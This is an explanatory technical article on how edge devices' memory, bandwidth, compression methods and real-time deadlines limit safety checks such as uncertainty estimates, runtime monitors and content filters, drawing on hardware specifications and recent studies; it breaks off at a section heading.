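# How Edge Hardware and Deadlines Limit AI Safety Techniques

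## Edge devices and how models are made to fit them

An edge device is a computer, such as a microcontroller, phone, car or robot, that runs a machine-learning model where the data is produced rather than in a data centre. Running the model there keeps private data on the device, avoids network delays and lets the device work offline. However, the model must fit within the device's memory, electrical power and computing capacity. Developers therefore compress models, mostly by storing their numbers with fewer bits or by training a small model to imitate a larger one.

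Both the small hardware and the compression bear on safety. The techniques at stake are these:

- An uncertainty estimate is a number for how likely the model's present output is to be wrong.
- A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs, internals or outputs during operation.
- A content filter screens the prompts and replies of a language model for harmful material, often by means of a separate classifier.
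- An explanation or internal readout shows which inputs or internal features produced an output.
- Trained refusal is a chat model's learned declining of harmful requests.

Refusal needs almost no extra memory or computing time because it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), but compression changes those weights. The other techniques usually need additional memory and computing time, which must come from the same supply used by the model they are meant to check.

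### Four kinds of device

Edge devices differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The table compares four recent products: a microcontroller (a single-chip computer for sensors and appliances) described in STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0*, a phone processor described in Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*, a vehicle computer described in NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, and NVIDIA's Jetson T5000, a robot computer. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read from memory. "About" marks a value calculated from the specifications.

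| | Microcontroller: STM32N6 | Phone: Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Vehicle: DRIVE AGX Thor | Robot: Jetson T5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4.2 MB on the chip | up to 24 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 0.4 to 0.8 GB/s per external port | about 85 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power | about 0.2 W (accelerator alone) | not published | 350 W (whole developer kit) | 40 to 130 W |
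| Operations per second | 600 billion | not published | up to 1,000 trillion (8-bit) | up to 1,035 trillion (8-bit) |

The microcontroller's bandwidth is calculated from a 16-bit port at 200 MHz, with one or two transfers per clock cycle. Its power is calculated from the efficiency of 3 trillion operations per second per watt listed on STMicroelectronics' overview page, *STM32N6*. Qualcomm gives a memory clock of 5,300 MHz but no bandwidth, so the 85 GB/s is based on an assumed two transfers per cycle on a 64-bit connection, the usual width in phones. The 350 W comes from a separate NVIDIA data sheet and covers a complete unit with its own power supply, so it is not directly comparable to the robot module's 40 to 130 W.

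The robot computer's 1,035 trillion operations is a "sparse" figure, which applies when the hardware can skip weights set to zero in a regular pattern. For ordinary dense networks, NVIDIA lists 517 trillion operations at 8-bit floating point. The vehicle figure is so close to 1,035 trillion that it is probably sparse too.

The STM32N6 is large for a microcontroller. STMicroelectronics says in its launch post, *STM32N6*, that the chip's 4.2 MB of built-in memory is the largest in the STM32 line. At one byte per weight, that could hold about four million weights, but the camera image, intermediate results and the application's own data also need room. The weights can be stored in external memory instead, but the chip then fetches them through a port hundreds of times slower than the memory in a car or robot.

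Memory bandwidth often limits a language model's speed more than arithmetic does. The model produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read nearly all the weights in use. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 GB, which the robot computer could read about 17 times a second, so it could produce at most about 17 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 4 GB, and the limit rises to about 68 tokens a second. The phone's limit for the same 4-bit model is about 21 tokens a second.

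Published speeds can be much higher than this. NVIDIA measured about 151 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a Jetson AGX Thor, but the test allowed up to eight requests at once, which can share each reading of the weights. Futurum Group's *Is Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 the Benchmark for Next-Gen Flagship Phones?* gives up to 220 tokens per second for the phone chip. At 85 GB/s, the chip could read less than 0.4 GB per token at that speed, so the figure must apply to a very small model or one that uses a shortcut such as speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks several together.

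Qualcomm's September 2026 phone chips ease the bandwidth limit in another way. Simons (2026) reported in *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* that both versions of the new Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 handle up to 32,000 tokens of text at once. The "Extreme" version also supports mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. In Qualcomm's example, about 3 billion parameters are active at a time, according to tbreak. At 4 bits per weight, that means reading 1.5 GB per token instead of 15 GB. All 15 GB must still be on the device, and many phones have less working memory than that. The speed gains Qualcomm advertises for the new chip's neural processor apply specifically to models in 4-bit integers, as Android Authority pointed out. Phones therefore normally run quantized models rather than full-precision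 ones.

Price also gives developers a reason to use less memory. NVIDIA plans to sell two smaller robot modules from the first quarter of 2027, the T3000 with 32 GB and the T2000 with 16 GB, and recommends the T3000 partly to cut costs while memory is expensive. It also reports that customers including the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their memory use by up to 15 GB to move from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one. NoTraffic, a traffic-camera firm, cut its use by 30% and gained room for more AI functions on its existing hardware. A monitor or a second model would need spare memory that developers could otherwise use for more functions or give up to save money.

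### A fixed forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Many edge accelerators perform only forward passes, using integer arithmetic. STMicroelectronics, for instance, describes its accelerator as a set of hardware units for inference functions, inference being the use of a model after training. Before a model goes onto such a chip, a compiler typically turns it into a fixed list of operations, merges neighbouring layers and reuses the same memory for successive layers' results. This saves memory and energy, but it can remove several things that safety techniques rely on.

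Fitting a model to an edge device can remove features that some safety techniques need, including gradients, random sampling and access to internal layers. A gradient measures how much the output would change with a small change in an input or a weight, and some explanation methods depend on it. Computing gradients takes a backward pass through the network, which requires keeping the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory, and an inference accelerator may not have the operations for it. Some uncertainty methods run the network many times, randomly switching off a different part each time, and look at the spread of the answers. A fixed list of operations does not allow for this random sampling. Internal layers can also become inaccessible, because a merged layer never writes out its intermediate result and a reused buffer soon overwrites any result it holds.

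Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) argue in *SNAP-UQ* that the common methods for estimating a model's uncertainty are impractical on microcontrollers that draw milliwatts, because they need several passes, extra branches in the network or stored history. In their tests, several competing methods did not fit in memory. Their method runs in a single pass with 8-bit weights, and it replaces the exponential function with a small look-up table because exponentials are awkward to compute in integer arithmetic. But it assumes that the program can read the activations (the values a layer outputs) of two or three internal layers during the pass. If the compiler has merged those layers with others, a developer would have to build the model differently from the start.

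None of this holds for every edge device. The graphics processor in NVIDIA's vehicle computer supports 32-, 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats, and Qualcomm lists support for 8- and 16-bit floating point as well as 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-bit integers on its phone accelerator. Even the STM32N6 has an ordinary processor core with floating-point hardware next to its accelerator. That core can often run operations the accelerator doesn't support, but far more slowly, which matters most when a response has a deadline.

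### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 in place of 16 or 32. The simplest method is round-to-nearest. For a group of weights $w_i$ and a precision of $b$ bits, it picks a scale $s$, divides each weight by it, rounds to the nearest whole number and keeps only that number:

$$q_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

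The clip function limits the result to the range that $b$ bits can represent, which is −8 to 7 for 4 bits. To use the weight, the device reverses the scaling by computing $\hat{w}_i = s\,q_i$.

If four weights are 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04, the largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, 1.2, −3.3 and 0.4, which round to 7, 1, −3 and 0. Multiplying by the scale again gives the weights the device works with, 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. The rounding errors (quantized weight minus original) are 0, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.04. The error never exceeds half the scale, but that is enough to turn a small weight such as 0.04 into 0.

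Because the largest weight sets the scale, a single outlier makes rounding coarser for the whole group. If the 0.70 were 1.40, the scale would double to 0.2 and the remaining weights would become 0.2, −0.4 and 0. Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale, which also has to be stored. A group of 32 weights at 4 bits each with one 16-bit scale averages 4.5 bits per weight, including the scale.

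Rounding increases perplexity more in some models than in others. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied round-to-nearest with one scale per output channel (the weights that feed one output of a layer) to two open language models. It then measured their perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, perplexity rose by 2.6% at 8 bits, 4.0% at 6 bits and 46% at 4 bits. For Pythia-70M, with 70 million, the increases were 1.0%, 15% and 371%. At 7 bits Gemma's perplexity fell by 5.6%, which suggests that small changes in perplexity are weak evidence of anything. The 4-bit results are also worse than users would normally see, because few developers would ship a 4-bit model rounded so crudely.

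Including the rounding in training can give better results. Quantization after training rounds a finished model, which needs little computing and at most a small set of sample inputs. Quantization during training (often called "quantization-aware training") uses the rounded weights in each forward pass while training updates a full-precision copy. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, the backward pass ignores it. The model can then settle on weights that still work after rounding, but this requires the training data and money for the extra training, and a hobbyist who downloads a chat model usually has neither.

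The same rounding can apply to both weights and activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, so a developer can choose their scales without time pressure. Activations change with every input, so the developer must either set their scales beforehand using sample inputs or calculate them during the run. If the scales are set beforehand, an unusual input, which is often the kind a safety check should catch, may produce activations outside the expected range, and these will be clipped. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, a common choice for language models.

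Language models also need memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about 131 kB per token at 16 bits. At 32,000 tokens, the limit of the new phone chips, it takes about 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model's own weights at 4 bits. Quantizing the weights alone therefore doesn't solve the memory problem for long conversations.

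Three names recur in the literature on compressed language models:

- GGUF is a file format from the open-source llama.cpp project that packs a model's weights, at any of several precisions, into one file with its vocabulary and settings.
- GPTQ is a method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come so as to offset the error so far, as measured on sample inputs.
- AWQ, or activation-aware weight quantization, is a method that uses sample inputs to find the weight channels that matter most and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.

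So "the 4-bit version" of a model can be any of several files with different rounding errors. A build is one such file, made from a particular full-precision model (the original) by a particular method at a particular precision.

### Distillation, pruning and the cost of being small

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A classifier or language model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature $T$ to that step:

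$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With teacher scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$ and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=2$. The higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers more visible, and that ranking carries information which the bare correct label lacks. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

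$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log p^{\text{student}}_y(1)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\big\|\,p^{\text{student}}(T)\right)$$

The first term penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct answer $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces.

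Many developers of language models train the student on text written by the teacher rather than on the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in NVIDIA's robot benchmarks, was trained this way. With either method, the student learns from the teacher's behaviour on prompts the developer chose. If those prompts contain no harmful requests, the training includes no examples of the teacher refusing them.

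Another compression method, pruning, removes the weights or whole units that seem to matter least. The simplest version sets the smallest weights to zero.

Developers often combine these methods, for instance by distilling a small model and then quantizing it. Distilling first can make quantizing more harmful, because small models tolerate rounding less well. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (saved copies of models at various stages of training) and fitted scaling laws that relate the damage from quantization to model size, number of training tokens and bit width. The damage was small for larger models and models with less training, but significantly greater for small models with a great deal of training. A plausible reason is that long training makes use of finer differences between weights,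 which rounding then erases, though the scaling laws only describe the pattern.

Models for edge devices tend to be small, because memory is limited, and trained for a long time, to get the most out of few weights. Both traits make quantization more damaging. Ouyang and colleagues also project that low-bit quantization may work poorly for future models trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, though this is an extrapolation, and better rounding methods or quantization during training could reduce the problem. They measured general performance, not safety, so their results do not show whether a quantized model refuses harmful requests less often. But the results make it risky to assume that a 4-bit build of a small phone model will hold up as well as a 4-bit build of a large one.

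## Real-time deadlines and the time left for safety checks

A safety check on an edge device has to meet a deadline as well as fit in memory. A deadline is the latest time at which an output is still useful or safe. It is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the whole system, as in a pacemaker or an engine controller. It is soft if a late output only loses some of its value, as with a slow chat reply. Many robot tasks fall between the two and can tolerate a small share of missed deadlines. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) aimed to keep that share to 2% for obstacle mapping, distance estimation and similar tasks.

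Jitter is the difference between a task's longest and shortest response times. The worst-case execution time is the longest a computation can take on given hardware, as opposed to its average. If a device must check an output before acting on it, the model and the check together have to fit within the deadline $D$:

$$T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{check}} \le D$$

For a hard deadline, both must be worst-case times with the two programs running together on the device, since each can slow the other. For a soft deadline, a developer might accept a total that stays within $D$ 99% of the time.

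### Why average speed is not enough

A system can average well below its deadline and still miss it often. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image classifier with a 100 ms deadline on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, an NVIDIA board, using the graphics processor (GPU) in one version and the ordinary processor (CPU) in the other. When other programs loaded the CPU to 25%, the CPU version took 33.4 ms on average, but the slowest 1% of runs took more than 111.4 ms. At ten runs a second, it would miss a deadline about every ten seconds. Under a heavier mixed load, its average rose to 104 ms.

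The GPU version stayed below 11 ms throughout, but it also used different software and a different number format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the processor. The classifier's outputs barely changed under load in either version, so an accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. This matters for safety checks because a developer may well put a small monitor on the CPU when the main model occupies the GPU.

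Developers can estimate a program's worst-case execution time by measurement or by analysis. To measure it, they run the program on many inputs and record the longest time. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a standard survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that this generally gives too low a figure, because the tests may never produce the worst combination of input and hardware state. Analysis calculates an upper bound from the program's code and a model of the hardware. The bound must never be below the true worst case, but it should be close to it so that developers don't reserve time the program never needs.

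Caches make this analysis hard. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, and an instruction finishes much sooner when its data is there than when the data must come from main memory. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with the state of the processor. Assuming the slow case at every step does not guarantee a safe bound. On one processor they describe, having an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower, because the processor then fetches further instructions based on a wrong prediction and has to undo the work.

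Shared memory also causes delays. On most edge boards the CPU and GPU use the same memory, so a check on one competes for bandwidth with a model on the other. Zhang and Ma tested NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer with the same rated bandwidth as the Jetson T5000, 273 GB/s. Robot tasks on the CPU ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower while a language model generated text on the GPU. They did not slow down on a server whose GPU has its own memory. Generating one token took 69 to 74 ms, longer than many of the robot tasks' deadlines of 45 to 70 ms, so pausing the model only between tokens would not be enough. Zhang and Ma's scheduler instead pauses it between groups of layers, which let the CPU tasks meet the 2% target.

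Dividing up the GPU does not solve the problem. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) found that software on Jetson boards can reserve some of the GPU's computing units for each program, but not a share of the memory system. A data-centre GPU tested in the same study can reserve both.

Devices also change their clock speeds to save power or avoid overheating. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) reports that running the memory on two Jetson boards at its lowest clock setting instead of its highest made median response times 5 to 15 times longer. Heat takes longer to slow a device, so a brief test can miss the slowdown. *ThermE* (2026) reports that an edge chip's built-in protection acted only after the chip had used up most of its thermal headroom, and then lowered the clocks in stages. Phones differ too.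 In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone went steeply from normal to hot under sustained use, while a Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed more gently under restricted settings.

Even a GPU with spare capacity can be late, because the CPU normally has to start each piece of its work. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) timed an image network on a workstation that was also running other programs. The median run took 0.83 ms, but one took 97.99 ms, even though the network had a reserved CPU core. Keeping the whole processing loop on the GPU removed such stalls, and in a separate camera-to-display test it cut the longest delay from 18.83 to 13.35 ms. The paper's framework does not yet define how such a loop exchanges data with programs on the CPU, so a developer would probably have to build a safety check into the loop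 itself.

*FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) timed an image network over 100,000 frames, just under an hour of video at 30 frames per second. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times the median, depending on the power mode and the run. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can configure for a particular task, the slowest frame took no more than 1.5 times the median. The paper also found that networks doing a fixed amount of work vary less in running time than those whose work depends on the scene, which is a reason to prefer safety checks with a fixed number of operations.

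The FPGA's timing was steadier, but it was much slower. Que and colleagues' full driving-perception system needs about 1.3 seconds per frame on it, against a target of 100 ms, and they could calculate a firm bound for only 11.6 ms of that work. For the rest, they rely on a timer that sends the previous output, marked as stale, whenever a new one is late. In tests with a lighter workload, all 300,000 frames had some output within 110.2 ms. But a pedestrian who first appears in a late frame is missing from the stale output.

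### A camera at 30 frames per second

A camera at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 ms. Suppose the system must finish each frame before the next arrives, and perception takes 22 ms. That leaves 11 ms for everything else, including safety checks. An 8 ms check fits, but a second run of the perception network would bring the total to 44 ms, which is too long. This rules out ensembles, which compare the outputs of several networks, unless the extra networks are much smaller or have their own hardware.

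The 11 ms are only guaranteed if perception never takes longer than 22 ms. If 22 ms is the median and the slowest frame takes 1.5 times as long, as on the FPGA, perception alone uses the full 33 ms. At 4.4 times the median, the highest ratio on the Jetson, perception takes 97 ms, or nearly three frame periods.

For a vehicle, delay translates into distance. A car at 60 mph covers 26.8 metres per second, so a delay of 200 ms means

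$$26.8 \times 0.2 \approx 5.4 \text{ metres}$$

of travel before the system can respond. (Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, give 5.3 m for the same case.) Using all of the 11 ms for a check adds only 0.3 m. A short, predictable check therefore costs little in distance, and the larger danger is an occasional long delay.

A system can process 30 frames a second and still respond 200 ms late if it works on several frames at once, so frame rate alone does not reveal such delays. Published rates are also usually averages. Karjol and Hanna's small detector, for example, averaged 464 frames per second at 8 bits over 1,000 runs on an NVIDIA RTX 5070, a consumer GPU. That figure does not give the worst case for a car's computer.

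### A language model that reasons before it answers

For a language model, the equivalent calculation starts from the speed limit that memory bandwidth sets. With $N$ weights read per token, $b$ bits per weight and a bandwidth of $B$ bytes per second, the limit is

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{N \times b/8}$$

The inputs here are again illustrative: a model with 3 billion parameters and a bandwidth of 60 GB/s. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights take up 1.69 GB and generation is limited to about 35 tokens a second. At 8.5 bits, they take up 3.19 GB and the limit is about 19. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the user waits about 14 seconds at the lower precision and 27 at the higher. The same applies to a guard model (a separate classifier for harmful prompts and replies) that reasons before giving its verdict.

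The assumed bandwidth is realistic for a small device. The Jetson Orin Nano has 68 GB/s, according to *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026). But actual speeds can be well below the limit. *HybridInfer* (Koul, 2026) reports that a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters generated 14 to 24 tokens a second on a cool Samsung Galaxy S25+, and 4 to 13 when heat slowed the phone down. At those speeds, 500 tokens take 21 to 36 seconds on the cool phone and 38 seconds to about two minutes on the hot one.

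The length of the reasoning is also unknown in advance. A developer can bound it only by setting a token limit. At 35 tokens a second, a limit of 32,000 tokens lets the model run for about 15 minutes. A lower limit shortens the longest possible wait but may cut the model off before it answers.

Using fewer bits per weight lets a model produce each token faster, but it can also lengthen the reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, June 2026) compared the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 2-bit builds of each. The 2-bit builds produced tokens 1.6 and 3 times as fast as the 16-bit originals. On easy questions, the larger model's 2-bit build also finished about 2.6 times as fast as the original.

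In eight of the 17 combinations of model and test, however, the 2-bit build often repeated itself or kept going after reaching an answer. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 12,222 tokens instead of 1,792, so it took more than four times as long as the original. Average accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. If reasoning grew by the same factor in the 3-billion-parameter example, 500 tokens would become about 3,400. At 2.25 bits per weight, the limit would be 71 tokens a second, and the wait would be about 48 seconds instead of 14.

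Alimaskina and colleagues recovered the lost speed by detecting repetition. When the model began to loop, their program returned any answer the model had already given. If there was none, it ran the question again on the 16-bit original. In the eight affected combinations, this was 2.2 times as fast as using the original alone. But a device that needs a 2-bit build to save memory is unlikely to have room for the original as well. Four-bit builds seem much safer. One of Qwen3-8B completed its reasoning every time, with average accuracy of 81% against 85% for the original. The experiments ran on data-centre GPUs, so the speed ratios may differ on edge devices. The longer reasoning would probably occur there too, because it comes from the rounded weights.

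### When to run the check

A check that is too slow to run before every action can sometimes run at another time or elsewhere. These options differ in how long they delay the action and how much they leave unchecked.

| Option | Delay before acting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | The full time of the check | Every output |
| Check in parallel | Almost none if the hardware has room | Every output, but the action has already begun |
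| Check every nth frame | None on unchecked frames | One frame in n |
| Send the input to a server | Network delay plus the server's computing time | Every output while connected, none offline |

Checking before acting is the simplest option if the check is quick. The driving monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) takes 2.49 ms on a CPU, at most 5% of the driving system's 50 to 100 ms control cycle. This leaves a wide margin, although Swami's results suggest that a developer should measure the monitor's running time again with the CPU under load.

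Running the check in parallel avoids most of the delay it would otherwise add. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a robot's monitor takes 26.96 ms to compute but adds only 0.008 ms of waiting, because it runs while the robot carries out its current action. The robot met its 100 ms deadline in all 500 measured steps, though that is less than a minute of operation. But the robot has already been moving for about 27 ms when the result arrives, so the monitor can only interrupt or correct the movement. Similarly, a chat program that checks a reply while displaying it may show the user part of a harmful answer before it stops.

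Checking every nth frame saves computing time but leaves gaps. With a check on every fifth frame at 30 frames per second, an error that begins just after a checked frame goes unexamined for 133 ms, or 3.6 m at 60 mph. The monitor can miss an error that lasts four frames or fewer. The gaps are much longer if the monitor is a large language model. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a hosted model took a median of 3.75 seconds to judge a car's driving plan, so it could check only about one plan in 38. A car at 60 mph travels 100 m in that time. Consecutive plans overlap for several seconds, so checking every plan may be unnecessary unless something sudden changes the plan between two checks.

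A server can run a larger model than the device can. When Koul sent requests to GPT-4o, a cloud model from OpenAI, the first token arrived after about half a second and the rest at 90 to 97 tokens a second. Half a second adds little to a chat reply that takes 14 seconds on the device, but a car at 60 mph covers 13 m in that time. Servers can be faster. In *Drive the Thoughts*, a second judge handled more than ten plans a second over a hosted connection. A moving car's mobile link would probably add delay, and it can fail. Sending the input away also means losing privacy and offline use, and the developer has to decide in advance whether the device may act unchecked when it has no connection.

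## Uncertainty estimates on small devices

A device that has to act without a connection must estimate locally when its model is likely to be wrong. The simplest measure is the probability the model gives to its top answer. It takes almost no extra computation, but it is often too high on the inputs where the model fails. Better estimates usually take more passes through the network or more memory, and several research groups have tried to get most of the benefit from a single pass.

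### What an uncertainty estimate measures

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, which for a neural network mostly means limited training data. *Digital Methods to Quantify Sensor Output Uncertainty in Real Time* (Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell, 2025) illustrates the difference with a fair coin toss, which no further information can settle, and a value of π known to 20 digits, which is uncertain only from the 21st digit on. For a car's camera, a road sign blurred by rain causes mainly aleatoric uncertainty, while a type of vehicle absent from the training images causes epistemic uncertainty.

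Small devices add epistemic uncertainty because they store numbers in few bits. Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell, who have a commercial interest in hardware that tracks such errors, studied a thermal camera that stores its factory correction values in rounded form. The rounding alone could shift a temperature reading by 5.35 °C, more than the sensor's nominal accuracy of ±3 °C. A network that treats the readings as exact cannot account for this error.

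Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a network reports 90% confidence on a thousand images, it should be right on about 900 of them. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of outputs $n_b$ in it:

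$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a network classifies 600 images with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then classifies another 400 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A well-calibrated network may still not be able to identify its errors. If it is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every image, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well a network identifies its errors with the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUROC of 1.

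Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles has no right answer for a photograph of a house number, so the detector should flag the image whatever the network's answer. Fog or sensor noise is a milder problem because a right answer still exists, though the network is more likely to miss it. Both are examples of distribution shift, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training.

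Developers can often improve calibration on data similar to the training data by dividing the network's raw scores by a fitted temperature. But Lamaakal and colleagues note that this generally fails when the inputs shift away from the training data, because networks then tend to become overconfident. Developers therefore can't rely on a correction fitted before the device shipped to hold in the field.

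### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, which the developer trains separately from different random starting weights. For each input, the device runs all $M$ networks and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

The spread of the averaged probabilities gives the total uncertainty. Its usual measure is the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the part that comes from their disagreement:

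$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose two networks estimate the probability that an image shows a pedestrian. If both output 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0, so the image itself is probably ambiguous. If one outputs 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's entropy is only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement. The training data probably did not determine how to classify such an image, so the uncertainty is mainly epistemic.

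Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The device runs the same input $N$ times with different units switched off, then treats the $N$ outputs like those of an ensemble. The device stores only one set of weights, but the time and energy still grow in proportion to $N$.

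*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) measured the time and memory needed for uncertainty estimates on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA robot computer. A single network that estimates the distance at every pixel of a camera image took 27 ms per image and 138 MB of memory. An ensemble of ten networks added 252 ms and 1,245 MB. At 279 ms per image, the ensemble could process only about one frame in eight from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

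The table compares four ways to estimate this network's uncertainty. A "noise output" is an extra output trained to predict aleatoric uncertainty. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The ECE comes from 100 indoor videos that differ from the training data.

| Method | Extra energy per image | Extra memory | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise output, one pass | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 0.24 |
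| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 0.24 |
| BatchEnsemble, 10 members | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB | 0.22 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 0.17 |

Monte Carlo dropout used as much energy as the full ensemble but was no better calibrated than the noise output. Sudhakar and colleagues applied dropout only to the later part of the network, so other set-ups might do better. But the weak result fits earlier studies, summarised in *VOLTA* (2026), in which ensembles clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), dropout represents the range of possible networks only crudely, so it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate.

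### Early exits, shared weights and recent history

An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network. Its prediction uses fewer layers than the network's final prediction, so the two can differ, and averaging them gives a rough ensemble from a single pass. Each exit still needs memory and computing time.

*QUTE* (2024) reduces that overhead by using the weights of early exits in several small classifiers at the end of the network. It reports models that are 59% smaller and 31% faster on average on low-power microcontrollers. The network's depth limits the number of classifiers, so, according to the paper, the estimates may not be good enough for some safety-critical uses.

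*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024) instead has its members share all their weights except those in the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hold very few weights. An ensemble of five thus takes up little more storage than one network. Lamaakal and colleagues say it needs close to the computation of a single pass. This seems optimistic, because the members' activations differ after the first separate normalization layer, so later layers have to process each member's separately. BatchEnsemble shares weights in a similar way, and on the Jetson it cut the extra memory from 1,245 MB to 2 MB but the extra energy by only 15%.

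A device that watches a continuous stream can also compare each output with recent ones. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, store the last 16 steps for images or 20 for audio and compare the present step with those one, two and four steps back. They compute four signals:

- how far the probabilities have moved,
- how far the final layer's activations have moved,
- how often the top answer has changed,
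- how low the present confidence is, and how small its lead over the second answer.

A weighted sum of these, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, gives the uncertainty $U_t$. The program blends it with the shortfall in confidence, where $C_t$ is the probability of the top answer and $\lambda$ sets the balance:

$$r_t = \lambda\,U_t + (1-\lambda)(1-C_t)$$

If $r_t$ is high compared with the values seen so far, for instance in the top tenth, the device declines to answer. A controller also caps the share of refusals at a level the developer sets. The stored history is small, at about 1,200 numbers for 16 steps with 64 activations and ten classes.

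TCUQ detected drops in accuracy better than the methods it was compared with, by 3 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, and took up about 50 to 60% less storage than early-exit and deep ensembles. But its signals measure change, so a network that gives the same wrong answer for several seconds looks stable, and a real change of scene may look like an error. Its relative threshold is also a weakness, because if fog sets in for an hour, high uncertainty scores become normal and the threshold rises. The budget also limits refusals, so the device may go on accepting most of its answers. TCUQ therefore seems better suited to short disturbances than to long ones.

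### Predicting the next layer's activations

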